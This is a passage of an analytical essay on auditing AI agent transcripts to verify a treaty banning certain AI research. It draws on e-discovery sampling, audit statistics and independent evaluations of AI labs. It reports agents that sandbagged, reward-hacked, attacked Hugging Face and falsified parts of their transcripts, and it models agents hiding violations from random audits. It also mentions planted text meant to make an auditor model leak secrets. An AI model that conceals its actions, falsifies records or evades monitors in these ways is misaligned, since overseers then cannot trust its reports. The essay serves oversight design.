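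Dropped flags should be the easiest to find. If the host commits to a hash of every transcript, the verifier knows how many labels to expect and will notice if one is missing. The commitment also stops the host from editing the transcripts later. The agreement should also require a notice in place of anything the host's leak check holds back. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared under such a rule. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed, and a treaty host would often have the same difficulty.

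Flags can also get lost by accident, as when the software in the Singapore study ignored the AI judge's notes. Software inside the sealed environment could catch such errors by comparing the agreed model's working notes with the labels that model released.

If work was never captured, the model has no transcript of it to reread. The evidence has to come from the network taps and chip measurements, or from other transcripts that mention the missing work. Lawyers look for similar clues in the documents their opponents hand over. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by the consultant Douglas Forrest for an association of electronic-evidence specialists, lists several, including unexplained gaps in the dates, people with far fewer documents than their colleagues, and reports that other documents mention but nobody produced. In the first invented transcript, the instruction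 to "repeat test 212" implies that someone had run test 212 before. If the log had no trace of the earlier run, the agreed model could report that the transcript refers to missing work without saying what the test was.

### How courts check the discard pile

Misses are harder to find, because nobody outside the sealed environment looks at permitted transcripts again. American courts have dealt for years with a similar problem, in which one side's software determines which documents its opponent will see. In a lawsuit, each side searches its own files and must hand over the documents that the other side's requests cover, called responsive documents. When there are millions of files, lawyers use software known as technology-assisted review. It learns from their decisions on some documents and ranks the rest by how likely they are to be responsive, and the lawyers leave the lowest-ranked ones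 unread.

The usual check is an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, a federal court defined elusion as the fraction of discarded documents that are relevant. The plaintiffs wanted such a sample, but the defendants offered only to discuss further searches if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. That offer would have been little help with documents the plaintiffs had no reason to suspect existed. A random sample doesn't require such a suspicion, which would make it attractive to a treaty verifier too.

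A more thorough test comes from a price-fixing case against chicken producers. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out this procedure for reviews that used software:

1. The side producing the documents draws 500 at random from those its review found responsive, 500 from those a human reviewer rejected, and 2,000 from those the software discarded unread.
2. It mixes all 3,000 together and removes any sign of where each came from.
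3. A lawyer who knows the case decides whether each document is responsive, without seeing the earlier decisions.
4. The other side receives a table of the results, and copies of any responsive documents that the review had missed, except those protected by legal privilege.
5. The two sides discuss whether the review is complete. If they can't agree, a special master (an expert appointed to assist the court) decides.

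The sample gives an estimate of recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review found:

recall = *F* / (*F* + *H* + *S*).

Here *F* is the estimated number of responsive documents among those the review accepted, *H* the number among those people rejected, and *S* the number among those the software discarded. Each estimate is the size of the pile multiplied by the share of its sample that the lawyer judged responsive. Forrest gives an invented example:

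| Pile | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by reviewers | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Discarded by software | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test alone would cover only the last row. Assuming the human reviewers made no mistakes, it would give an elusion rate of 2% and recall of 76% (250,000 out of 330,000). The full sample gives recall of 37% (225,000 out of 605,000). Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but a comparison on real documents found the same bias. In one instance, the elusion method gave recall of 91%, while the fuller sample gave 55%. ACEDS also reports that courts in two large cases, over assaults on Uber passengers and the price of insulin, rejected elusion-only plans and required the chicken-case procedure.

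A treaty audit would need the same breadth. Human reviewers would clear many of the runs that the agreed model labelled "needs review", and could be careless or under pressure from their government. The auditor should therefore sample the runs they cleared as well as those the model labelled "permitted".

Three features of the court procedure would cause trouble in a treaty. The side producing the documents may choose the lawyer who reads the sample, even one who took part in the original review. This is tolerable when a judge can punish dishonesty, but rival states have no such judge. Gilbert's order also assumes that the document collection is complete, so the test can't detect material that was never captured. And it describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, depending on how many documents the review missed and whether they contain anything new. Missing that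 share of the documents matters more under a treaty, because a single missed experiment on a new training method may be the whole violation, whereas a missed email often repeats what other emails contain.

### Generative AI in document review

Lawyers now also use language models for this work. US courts have accepted the older software since 2012, but Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) notes that no authority had yet declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents are responsive.

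The best evidence on how well language models find responsive documents comes from a study by the law firm Redgrave, which Cameron reviews in *Gen AI TAR*. Redgrave's team ran two reviews of 45,004 documents from an opioid maker's archive. A document counted as responsive if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. This is closer to judging treaty compliance than a search by topic would be. A language model found 88% of the responsive documents and needed 18 hours of one lawyer's time. A team of 24 people using the older software found 64% in 1,123 hours. The language model also wrongly flagged more documents.

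The human team's own elusion test had reported 100% recall. The sample contained no responsive documents because the software had discarded none that mattered. The team's reviewers had wrongly rejected the missing documents earlier, and the software then learned from those mistakes.

Even the 88% depends on a single expert, who read 1,000 documents without seeing any earlier decisions and marked 73 as responsive. The researchers then showed the expert the model's reasons for classifying some of the others differently, and the expert changed ten to responsive and six to borderline. Either the first reading had missed at least 12% of the responsive documents, or the model's reasons had led the expert into some errors. Cameron points out that nobody checked which. The study also tested only yes-or-no decisions. Lawyers have no comparable test for AI summaries, because there is no set of correct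 answers to score a summary against, and treaty verifiers would have the same problem.

### When violations are rare

Samples of a few thousand documents work in lawsuits because responsive documents are common. In Redgrave's study, they made up about 7% of the expert's sample. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* warns that random sampling becomes more burdensome as responsive documents get rarer. Treaty violations might be thousands of times rarer than responsive documents are in lawsuits.

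Suppose an auditor reads *n* random transcripts and finds no violations. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

which is roughly 3/*n*. For 3,000 transcripts, the limit is about 0.1%. That sounds reassuring, but 0.1% of a million transcripts is 1,000 violations.

The agreed model's recall would be just as uncertain. In the earlier example, the model caught 95 of 100 violations in a million transcripts and missed five. A sample of 3,000 from the roughly 990,000 unflagged transcripts has a 1.5% chance of including any of the five. Otherwise the sample is clean, and the auditor can conclude only that the model missed between zero and about 990 violations. Its recall could be anything from 9% to 100%.

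The table gives the chance that a random sample from a million transcripts includes at least one that records a violation.

| Transcripts read | Violation left 1 transcript | Violation left 20 | Violations left 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 6% | 95% |
| 11,000 | 1.1% | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 34,000 | 3.4% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 139,000 | 14% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A sample of 3,000 would therefore almost always miss a small project that left 20 transcripts. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20, the auditor would have to read about 14% of all the transcripts. The auditor also has to recognize the violation. One who overlooked 12% of violations, as the expert in Redgrave's study may have done, would have to read about 16% to have the same chance of finding one.

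People couldn't read this much. At 250 words a minute, one person would need four hours to read a transcript as long as the pipeline agent's. A large laboratory might produce a million transcripts in three weeks, and reading 139,000 of them in that time would take more than 4,600 full-time readers. Even 3,000 transcripts would take 100 readers. AI would have to do most of the reading, and its own mistakes would need checking.

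Random sampling, like the spot checks for false reports, is much better at detecting a long-running program than at detecting an experiment that lasts one afternoon. If a project left 20 incriminating transcripts in every million, and the auditor read 3,000 of each million for a year, the chance of reading at least one incriminating transcript would reach about 64%.

### Looking where a violation would leave traces

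Auditors can improve these odds by sampling from transcripts that are more likely to show a violation. Suppose that only 20,000 of the million runs started a training job, and that all 20 transcripts of the hidden project are among them. A random sample of 3,000 from this smaller group would have a 96% chance of including at least one, compared with 6% before. If only half of the project's transcripts were in the group, the chance would still be 80%. The chance of including the pipeline agent's single transcript, if it were in the group, would rise from 0.3% to 15%.

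Other signs could narrow the search further, such as an agent deleting code after running it, an agent starting a job unrelated to its instructions, or the agreed model coming close to choosing a different label. The size of the job would be a poor guide. Dean and Larsen would weight the random draw of their 30 published projects by how much computing each used, which is sensible for checking totals but would almost never select a job of 48 chip-hours.

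Targeting works only when cheating leaves the signs that the auditor looks for, and a host that knew those signs could avoid some of them by splitting the experiment among several agents. The auditor should therefore reserve part of the sample for purely random draws. Using 2,500 of the 3,000 readings on runs with training jobs would reduce the 96% to 93%, and the other 500 could reveal a kind of violation nobody had thought of.

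The host also has reason to worry about targeting, because a verifier free to choose which runs to audit could always pick those with military labels and call them suspicious. The two sides could agree in advance on a list of signs that a run is suspicious, and let the verifier choose only how much weight to give each one.

### Planting violations

When violations are rare, a sample of real transcripts can't measure the miss rate precisely, but the verifier can also test the model with planted violations. Certifiers would already have tested the model on invented transcripts. The verifier would mix such transcripts into the daily stream and count how many the model flagged. If the model flagged all of 300 planted violations, its miss rate on violations like those would be below 1% with 95% confidence. If it flagged 95 out of 100, and investigators confirmed 95 genuine violations over the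 same period, it would be reasonable to estimate that the model had missed five more genuine ones.

These estimates depend on the planted violations being as hard to spot as real ones. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) explains that researchers typically produce examples of sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task, then editing that instruction out of its reasoning. A verifier could similarly tell an agent to slip a test of a training method into a maintenance job, then delete the instruction. The method could be one that the host had never declared using but that researchers had already published, so the test would create no new knowledge. The treaty would still need to exempt the test.

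Hall and Thompson reran METR's test on its collection of agent transcripts with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At a false alarm rate of 5% on harmless runs, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking, up from 87% in METR's test, but still only around 80% of the sandbagging. They conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behavior is, but not yet suitable when nearly every case must be caught. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label any of the transcripts. A model the treaty parties agree on might also refuse, so the treaty should count a missing answer as "needs review".

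A planted violation tests different parts of the system depending on where the verifier inserts it. If the verifier gives the agreed model a finished transcript containing the violation, the test covers only the model and the release of the report. If the verifier has an agent carry out the planted job on the host's machines, the test also covers whether the logging software records everything. If that job isn't flagged, the verifier would know that some part of the system had failed, but not which part.

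To allow this, the host would have to accept planted transcripts in its own system without knowing which ones they were. A planted transcript might contain text designed to make the agreed model reveal secrets, as in the attack on Clio. A neutral panel could check the planted transcripts for such text and keep a sealed list of them until the results were in. The host might still recognize a planted transcript, because an invented customer has no billing history.

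### A second reader for the same transcripts

Another way to find misses is to run a different model on the transcripts that the agreed model cleared. As the earlier calculation for two models showed, the benefit depends on how much their errors overlap, and models may share weaknesses. Hall and Thompson relay METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used to analyze transcripts, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. If two models did this with the pipeline transcript, both might classify the experiment as just part of speeding up the pipeline.

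A second model can point a human reader to particular entries, which is useful even if nobody trusts its labels. In Redgrave's study, the language model's reasons changed the expert's mind in 16 of 151 close calls. Cameron worries that fluent, well-cited reasons may persuade people even when the reasons are wrong. So a treaty reviewer should record an opinion before seeing the model's reasons, and the model should sometimes be used to generate arguments that a flagged run was harmless.

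The host would have to store its transcripts for longer and let another model, perhaps one chosen by its rival, read all of them. The host would want to test that model for leaks first, but it could also use the test to practise fooling the model. The two sides could instead approve several models in advance and pick one at random after the host had committed to its transcripts. To be sure of hiding something, the host would then have to write transcripts that could fool every model on the list.

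### Letting a few people see the originals

Some disputes will need a person to read the raw transcript. The host could admit a few cleared inspectors who would read on its premises, take nothing away and report only "violation", "no violation" or "can't tell". Without the third option, an inspector might report "no violation" for a run that was unclear.

AI companies have already tried a looser version of this kind of audit. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. They read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. It let them quote 30 excerpts of the reasoning, while their private version contained over 100. The report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing else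 important to the conclusions, except where noted.

The visit exposed several weaknesses that a treaty inspection would share. METR's team found the early data incomplete. OpenAI invited the team back to work with a fuller set, but a small part of the relevant activity was still missing. The transcripts were so long that the team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as "often-unreliable". The team also knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. The team writes that this concern affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A treaty would reduce that pressure by making access an obligation.

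An inspector who can't publish the evidence can still contradict the host. METR read a private version of Anthropic's report before writing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold. Readers who trust METR can learn from its judgment without seeing the evidence, but a rival government would need a reason to trust the inspectors in the same way.

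Confidential inspection requires the largest concession from the host, because inspectors can't be made to forget what they have read. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to have complete transcripts, the ability to run the models involved, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. No government would allow a rival's citizens all of this at a military site. A government might allow two inspectors, perhaps one from each side or both from neutral countries, to read a fixed number of transcripts a year. The verifier would also have to accept a one-word answer from inspectors who couldn't explain it.

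### Audits of agents that can hide the evidence

An agent that expects any of these audits may behave better, or may hide its actions more carefully. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask when random audits are enough to make an agent follow the rules. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorized action and an unauthorized one, and how much effort to put into concealing the unauthorized one. The company that runs the agent chooses how often to audit, how to score the agent and how heavily to penalize violations.

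In simplified form, let *g* be the agent's gain from a violation and *c* the cost of concealing it. Let *q* be the chance that an audit still finds the evidence, and *s* the penalty. The agent does better by obeying if the probability of an audit is greater than

(*g* − *c*) / (*q* × *s*)

for every method of concealment it could use. Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 1,000. Without concealment, and with an audit that always finds the evidence, it is enough to audit slightly more than 1% of runs. If the agent can spend 2 to reduce the chance of finding the evidence to 10%, the company has to audit more than 8%. If the same 2 buys complete erasure, *q* is zero, and the agent comes out 8 ahead even if the company audits every run and makes the penalty a million.

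Rare audits can deter every type of agent only if evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, agents can't find out beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. When agents can easily erase the evidence, the company has to make concealment harder or violations less attractive, for instance by giving an agent credit for stopping when it can't do a task properly.

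Gans and Holden also show that more auditing can make the remaining violations harder to catch, because agents that still cheat put more effort into concealment. A verifier that doubled its audits and found fewer violations couldn't be sure that fewer had occurred. Gans and Holden use the Hugging Face incident as an example. METR estimates that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it appear that they had run different commands, but the evidence of the main violation survived. In Gans and Holden's account, the oversight failed because the worst penalty the agents expected was losing credit for the task, and because the scoring method was fixed in advance, which made it worthwhile for the agents to investigate it.

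These mathematical results concern an AI agent and the company that controls it. They would help a host keep its own agents from straying as the pipeline agent did, but a host that wanted the restricted research would have no reason to set such penalties.

Applying the model to the host itself is an inference, and the main difference is the penalty. A company can set any penalty in an agent's training, but nobody sets a state's objectives, and a state that faces a severe enough penalty can leave the treaty. Suppose a government would gain one unit of value from a secret experiment and lose five from the worst response it fears. It would then cheat unless it expected at least a 20% chance of getting caught. If the experiment left 20 transcripts in a million, the auditor would have to read about 11,000 of the million at random to reach that chance, far fewer than the 139,000 needed for near-certain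 detection. If it left only one, the auditor would have to read 200,000. If the host could keep the experiment out of the record entirely, no amount of reading would deter it. Spending money on capturing traffic before the host can alter it may therefore do more good than spending it on larger samples.

### How much doubt is acceptable

Engineers can calculate that reading 11,000 transcripts gives a 20% chance of finding a small project, but they can't say whether 20% is enough. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced a similar question between 1958 and 1963, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory.

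The National Security Archive (2003) traces the early American figure of 20 inspections a year to a plan to sample 20% of unidentified seismic events in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 such events a year. The Kennedy administration later treated eight to ten inspections as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev offered two or three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that by early 1963 the dispute was between three inspections and seven.

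If a state had hidden five tests among 100 events and inspectors had chosen sites at random, 20 inspections would have had a 68% chance of reaching at least one test, seven a 31% chance, and three a 14% chance. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious events would have done better. Daley describes both governments' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and none of these figures marks a point at which a test ban becomes safe.

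The Americans also disagreed among themselves. Secretary of State Christian Herter would have settled for an "imperfect" system that discouraged cheating, while conservative senators insisted on an ironclad one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, thought the risk of having no treaty was greater than the risk of undetected tests. Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as spying. The National Security Archive quotes his later admission that inspectors would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position".

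Daley expects the same conflict over AI agreements and thinks it could reinforce itself. Fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access. He suggests that the two sides test verification systems together before their positions harden, using cheating methods agreed on in advance, and publish the conclusions with their margins of error. Joint testing would not remove the politics. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the strength of verification in 31 arms agreements on a 100-point scale. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. Wan and colleagues attribute such exceptions more to the politics of the negotiations than to the danger of the weapons.

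Negotiators of a research ban would therefore have to choose the smallest violation an audit must be able to find, the chance of finding it and the time allowed. They should write these numbers down, because spoken figures can be disputed later. In late 1962, after two informal conversations, Soviet officials believed that an American negotiator had offered two to four inspections. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the negotiator maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present.

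The two sides never agreed on a number of inspections. When the final talks opened in Moscow on July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three, according to a telegram in the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*. The treaty that followed banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground testing legal. Governments that couldn't agree on how to audit agent transcripts might make a similar bargain, banning the large training runs they could see from outside and allowing small experiments.

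## Whether an AI filter beats human inspectors, open research or a research ban

Verifiers of a treaty that banned only large training runs would have little use for an AI filter, because they could count chips and measure electricity without reading transcripts. The case for a filter depends on four claims. If any one is false, another arrangement would probably work better.

| Claim | Better choice if the claim is false |
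|---|---|
| Verifiers need to know what research a host did, and computing totals won't tell them. | A limit on computing, or a ban on all large-scale AI research |
| Hosts will not release that information. | Open research |
| People can't read it all. | Human inspectors |
| An AI model can read it, and both sides can trust the model. | Whichever of the others the two sides can accept |

### Computing totals or content

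The pipeline agent's experiment took 48 chip-hours, far too few to stand out in a company's computing total. A verifier enforcing a ban on new training methods therefore needs to know what the chips were doing. Negotiators could instead choose a cruder rule, such as a ban on all AI research that needs a lot of computing. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, considered this option in a plan for a US–China agreement published in July 2026. The group thinks governments could enforce such a ban with declarations and physical inspections, without digital access to each other's clusters. Verifiers would not have to decide whether a training method was new, because nobody could train a large model with it.

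Small experiments would continue under such a ban, and their results would add up. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a hidden project that started two years into the ban would need only a ninth of the computing power it would have needed at the outset. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, since researchers could no longer test their ideas at scale. Negotiators who want to stop this progress have to restrict small experiments too, and verifiers then need to see the content of agent transcripts. A government that could tolerate gradual improvement in methods could do without a filter.

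### Hosts already show outsiders a lot

AI companies have been showing outsiders more and more of their content, so the claim that hosts will not release it is too strong. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a similar review the following March, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

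Access widened again in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. In October METR proposed giving evaluators direct access to companies' internal transcripts. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) points out that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

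Direct access to transcripts would show a verifier much more than any filter could. An evaluator could follow an unexpected clue, ask for the previous run, and notice a violation that nobody had listed. But the companies chose these evaluators and cooperated with them. METR said the practices in its 2025 review would not hold up against a developer who tried to game them.

Anthropic also gives evaluators deep access partly because it can't publish everything. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. The company wants to keep those details from readers like an inspector from a rival state. So the claim holds between rivals, though it is already failing between companies and evaluators they trust.

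### Reading everything or asking the right people

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research gives an idea of how many transcripts human inspectors could read. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours. If they had spent all that time reading transcripts as long as the pipeline agent's, which take four hours each, they would have finished 275. A laboratory of 1,000 researchers might produce about 3.7 million transcripts in the same eleven weeks.

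METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, rather than trying to read everything. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people above all. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes his view that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. A good interviewer can ask which results surprised the staff or why a project ended. A filter with a fixed list of labels couldn't be used to ask such questions.

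Interviews are less useful when staff don't know the answer, and the employee in the pipeline case may never have heard about the new training method. As agents do more of the research, more of what happened will be known only from the record. Because random samples usually miss small projects, a person or an AI has to read a large part of that record. METR's team at OpenAI already used AI agents for much of its reading. In practice, human inspectors would use AI too. The main difference from a filter is that they could open the raw text and remember it.

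Human inspection has two other difficulties. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Those experts are scarce and expensive. Krywko reports a worry that auditors who sit beside a company's staff and drink with them on Fridays will find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Capture would probably be a smaller problem under a treaty, because inspectors from a rival state would have little sympathy for the host, but the host would worry more that they were spies.

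### A reader both sides can trust

The claim that the agreed model can be trusted is the weakest of the four. The verifier takes most of the risk because it relies on the model's judgement. Even the best AI auditors in Hall and Thompson's tests missed about a fifth of the deliberate underperformance.

The nonprofit laboratory Transluce added another reason for doubt in August 2026, when it reported that leading models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. According to Krywko, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote that they recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

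An agreed model could usually infer from a transcript whose work it was labeling. If it treated American and Chinese laboratories even slightly differently, both governments would have grounds to reject its labels. Certifiers could test for this by swapping the names in a set of transcripts and checking whether any labels changed. They would have to swap subtler clues too, such as the language of code comments and the brand of chip.

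Supporters of a filter can reply that the alternative is a human reader, whose loyalties are no easier to inspect. Two governments can run the same model on a thousand planted violations, compare its mistakes with those of a second model, and erase its memory afterwards, none of which they can do with a person. This is a good argument for using a filter as one source of evidence, but it does little to justify treating a lack of flagged violations as proof that none occurred.

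### When the company controls the redactions

Nobody has tried an AI filter between rival states, but AI companies have repeatedly redacted what outside evaluators wanted to publish. The effect of these redactions depended heavily on the subject.

| Report | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR on risks from agents inside four companies, early 2026 | Redact non-public information | No further redactions of important information, except where the report noted them |
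| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Redact any part or veto publication | No redactions |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative |

The October review involved little confidential evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal risk report. The November assessment examined Anthropic's research itself. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic said it had redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

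That reason is plausible, and it would apply to nearly everything a research ban covers. Three reports are too few to establish a pattern, but hosts would probably redact more as the questions got closer to how they do their research, which is nearly all a treaty verifier would ask about.

Readers of the November assessment therefore had to judge the conclusion from the weaker part of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which might have shown whether the acceleration would continue. He infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A treaty body cannot compel a state to disclose evidence in the way a legislature can compel a company in its own country.

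Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a private text and a public one can differ even when both are true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

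If a treaty had set its limit at a factor of two, a verifier who read the public sentence would have recorded compliance, whereas the private version would have justified a "needs review" label. An agreed model with access to the private figures could have given that label without releasing the figures.

An agreed model would also apply its redaction rules equally to welcome and unwelcome findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised that the company will not redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable, but outsiders can't easily check this. Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Under a treaty, redaction would still be political, but the two sides would argue about the rules before either knew which findings those rules would hide.

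### Questions fixed in advance

METR faced constraints besides redaction. Cotra (2026) writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that, for its report on the four companies, METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to misalignment risk. It therefore had to plan its argument before seeing the evidence, and then design questions to fit the argument. It couldn't make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them.

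A friend told Cotra that this was like checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

Secrecy also made it harder for METR to think about what it had learned. For months, only a small group there could see and discuss all the evidence. When the group working on the risk report could finally talk to more of their peers, considerations came up that they hadn't thought of. In a separate exercise, one employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences and had to avoid revealing anything in meetings with a manager.

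An AI filter would remove the lawyers but make the other problems worse. The parties would have to agree months or years ahead on the questions it would answer, and the model would keep no memory between jobs. If agents found a way of doing restricted research that the negotiators hadn't imagined, the model might have no label for it except "none of these". Nobody outside could discuss the evidence.

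METR also says that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. If experts with full access and eleven weeks found the evidence that ambiguous, a one-word label on such a question would be of little use. A filter is better suited to narrower questions, such as whether an agent trained a model with an undeclared method.

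### Four options from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's plan allows AI research to continue under joint US–Chinese regulation, so the main question is who should see that research. Whatever the answer, the group wants each government to be able to verify the other's use of computing without trusting it, and wants model weights to stay secure. It compares four options for access.

| Option | Who sees the research | What leaves the research data centers | Share of algorithmic progress that would leak |
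|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Nearly all research, but not weights, much of the training data and a little other sensitive information | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers, plus US and Chinese auditors, inside a guarded boundary | Partly redacted reports that both sides approve, model weights, and the researchers themselves | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave | Model weights only | about 14% |
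| Shutdown | Nobody, since large-scale research stops | Nothing new | no estimate |

The group calls its percentages very rough best guesses, says its members are not security experts, and invites security experts to make better estimates. The figures are useful mainly for comparing the options. The estimated leakage falls a lot only when nobody may leave the laboratories. Closing them to the public reduces it by just 20 percentage points, because researchers would still go in and out with the most important ideas in their heads.

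Filtered transparency relies on human auditors inside the boundary, whereas an AI filter would use an agreed model that reads transcripts and releases only labels. The auditors see enough to make judgement calls, then write reports that both sides redact and approve. The AI Futures Project did not estimate leakage for an AI filter. The figure might be well below 47%, since no foreign auditor would learn the host's methods and labels carry so little information. But a rival's spies could still approach the host's own researchers outside work, as they can now.

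Under algorithmic security, the strictest version of the auditors' option, auditors would stay on site and send no information out. The weakness is that people outside would have to trust them completely. The group rejects even redacted reports here, partly because someone could hide model weights in them. That danger seems small for short reports, because the weights are far too large to fit, but a few sentences could be enough to reveal a new training method.

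### Why the group prefers openness

The AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency. The research data centers would keep weights and some data in a closed database that nobody could read directly. Code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI agents would go into a second database, from which outsiders could request almost anything. They could also ask an AI to search it and write a short report, for example on the state of a field. This AI would do much the same reading as an agreed model, but it would be there for everyone's convenience and would not have to hide the methods it found.

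Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte a second would help protect the weights. At that rate, sending a transcript as long as the pipeline agent's would take less than half a second, and sending a million of them would take about four days. Stealing a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 12 days using the whole connection, so the limit alone would be weak protection. The scheme would also publish a copy of everything sent out, which would make a theft of that size hard to conceal.

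The group favors openness mainly because it fears bad decisions by governments and companies more than it fears leaks. Officials would have to judge whether a new design was safe, and under secrecy the only experts with current knowledge would work for the companies that wanted approval. Competitors, academics and the public could check the companies' safety claims if they could see the evidence. Openness would also make it harder for a company or government to train hidden loyalties into a model. And companies would have less reason to race for better methods that their rivals would see at once.

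Openness could also help catch cheating. A host can practise fooling an agreed model by testing on its own copy, but it can't do the same with thousands of outsiders, who may analyze the same logs in ways it has not foreseen.

The group admits that the scheme has serious drawbacks. Better methods would reach covert projects, companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch would probably object. Cotra would welcome the scheme but thinks it would be very hard to achieve, since companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects governments to settle for a more limited scheme that relies on outside auditors.

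Openness would also conflict with a research ban. If the pipeline agent's transcript became public, anyone could find the violation, but they could also copy the training method and use 30% less computing. The AI Futures Project proposes stopping people from developing dangerous methods, which works only if agents obey. A filter would let the verifier learn of a violation without spreading the agent's discovery.

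### Leaks, oversight and the precision of rules

The two camps disagree about the filter because they fear different failures. People who think disaster is most likely to come from a covert project using stolen methods will want as little information as possible to leave the inspected site, so they will find a filter attractive. People who expect officials to approve a dangerous system for lack of good advice will think the filter adds to that risk. Better engineering would not settle the disagreement, because even if a model leaked nothing and never missed a listed violation, outside scientists still couldn't judge whether the list was any good.

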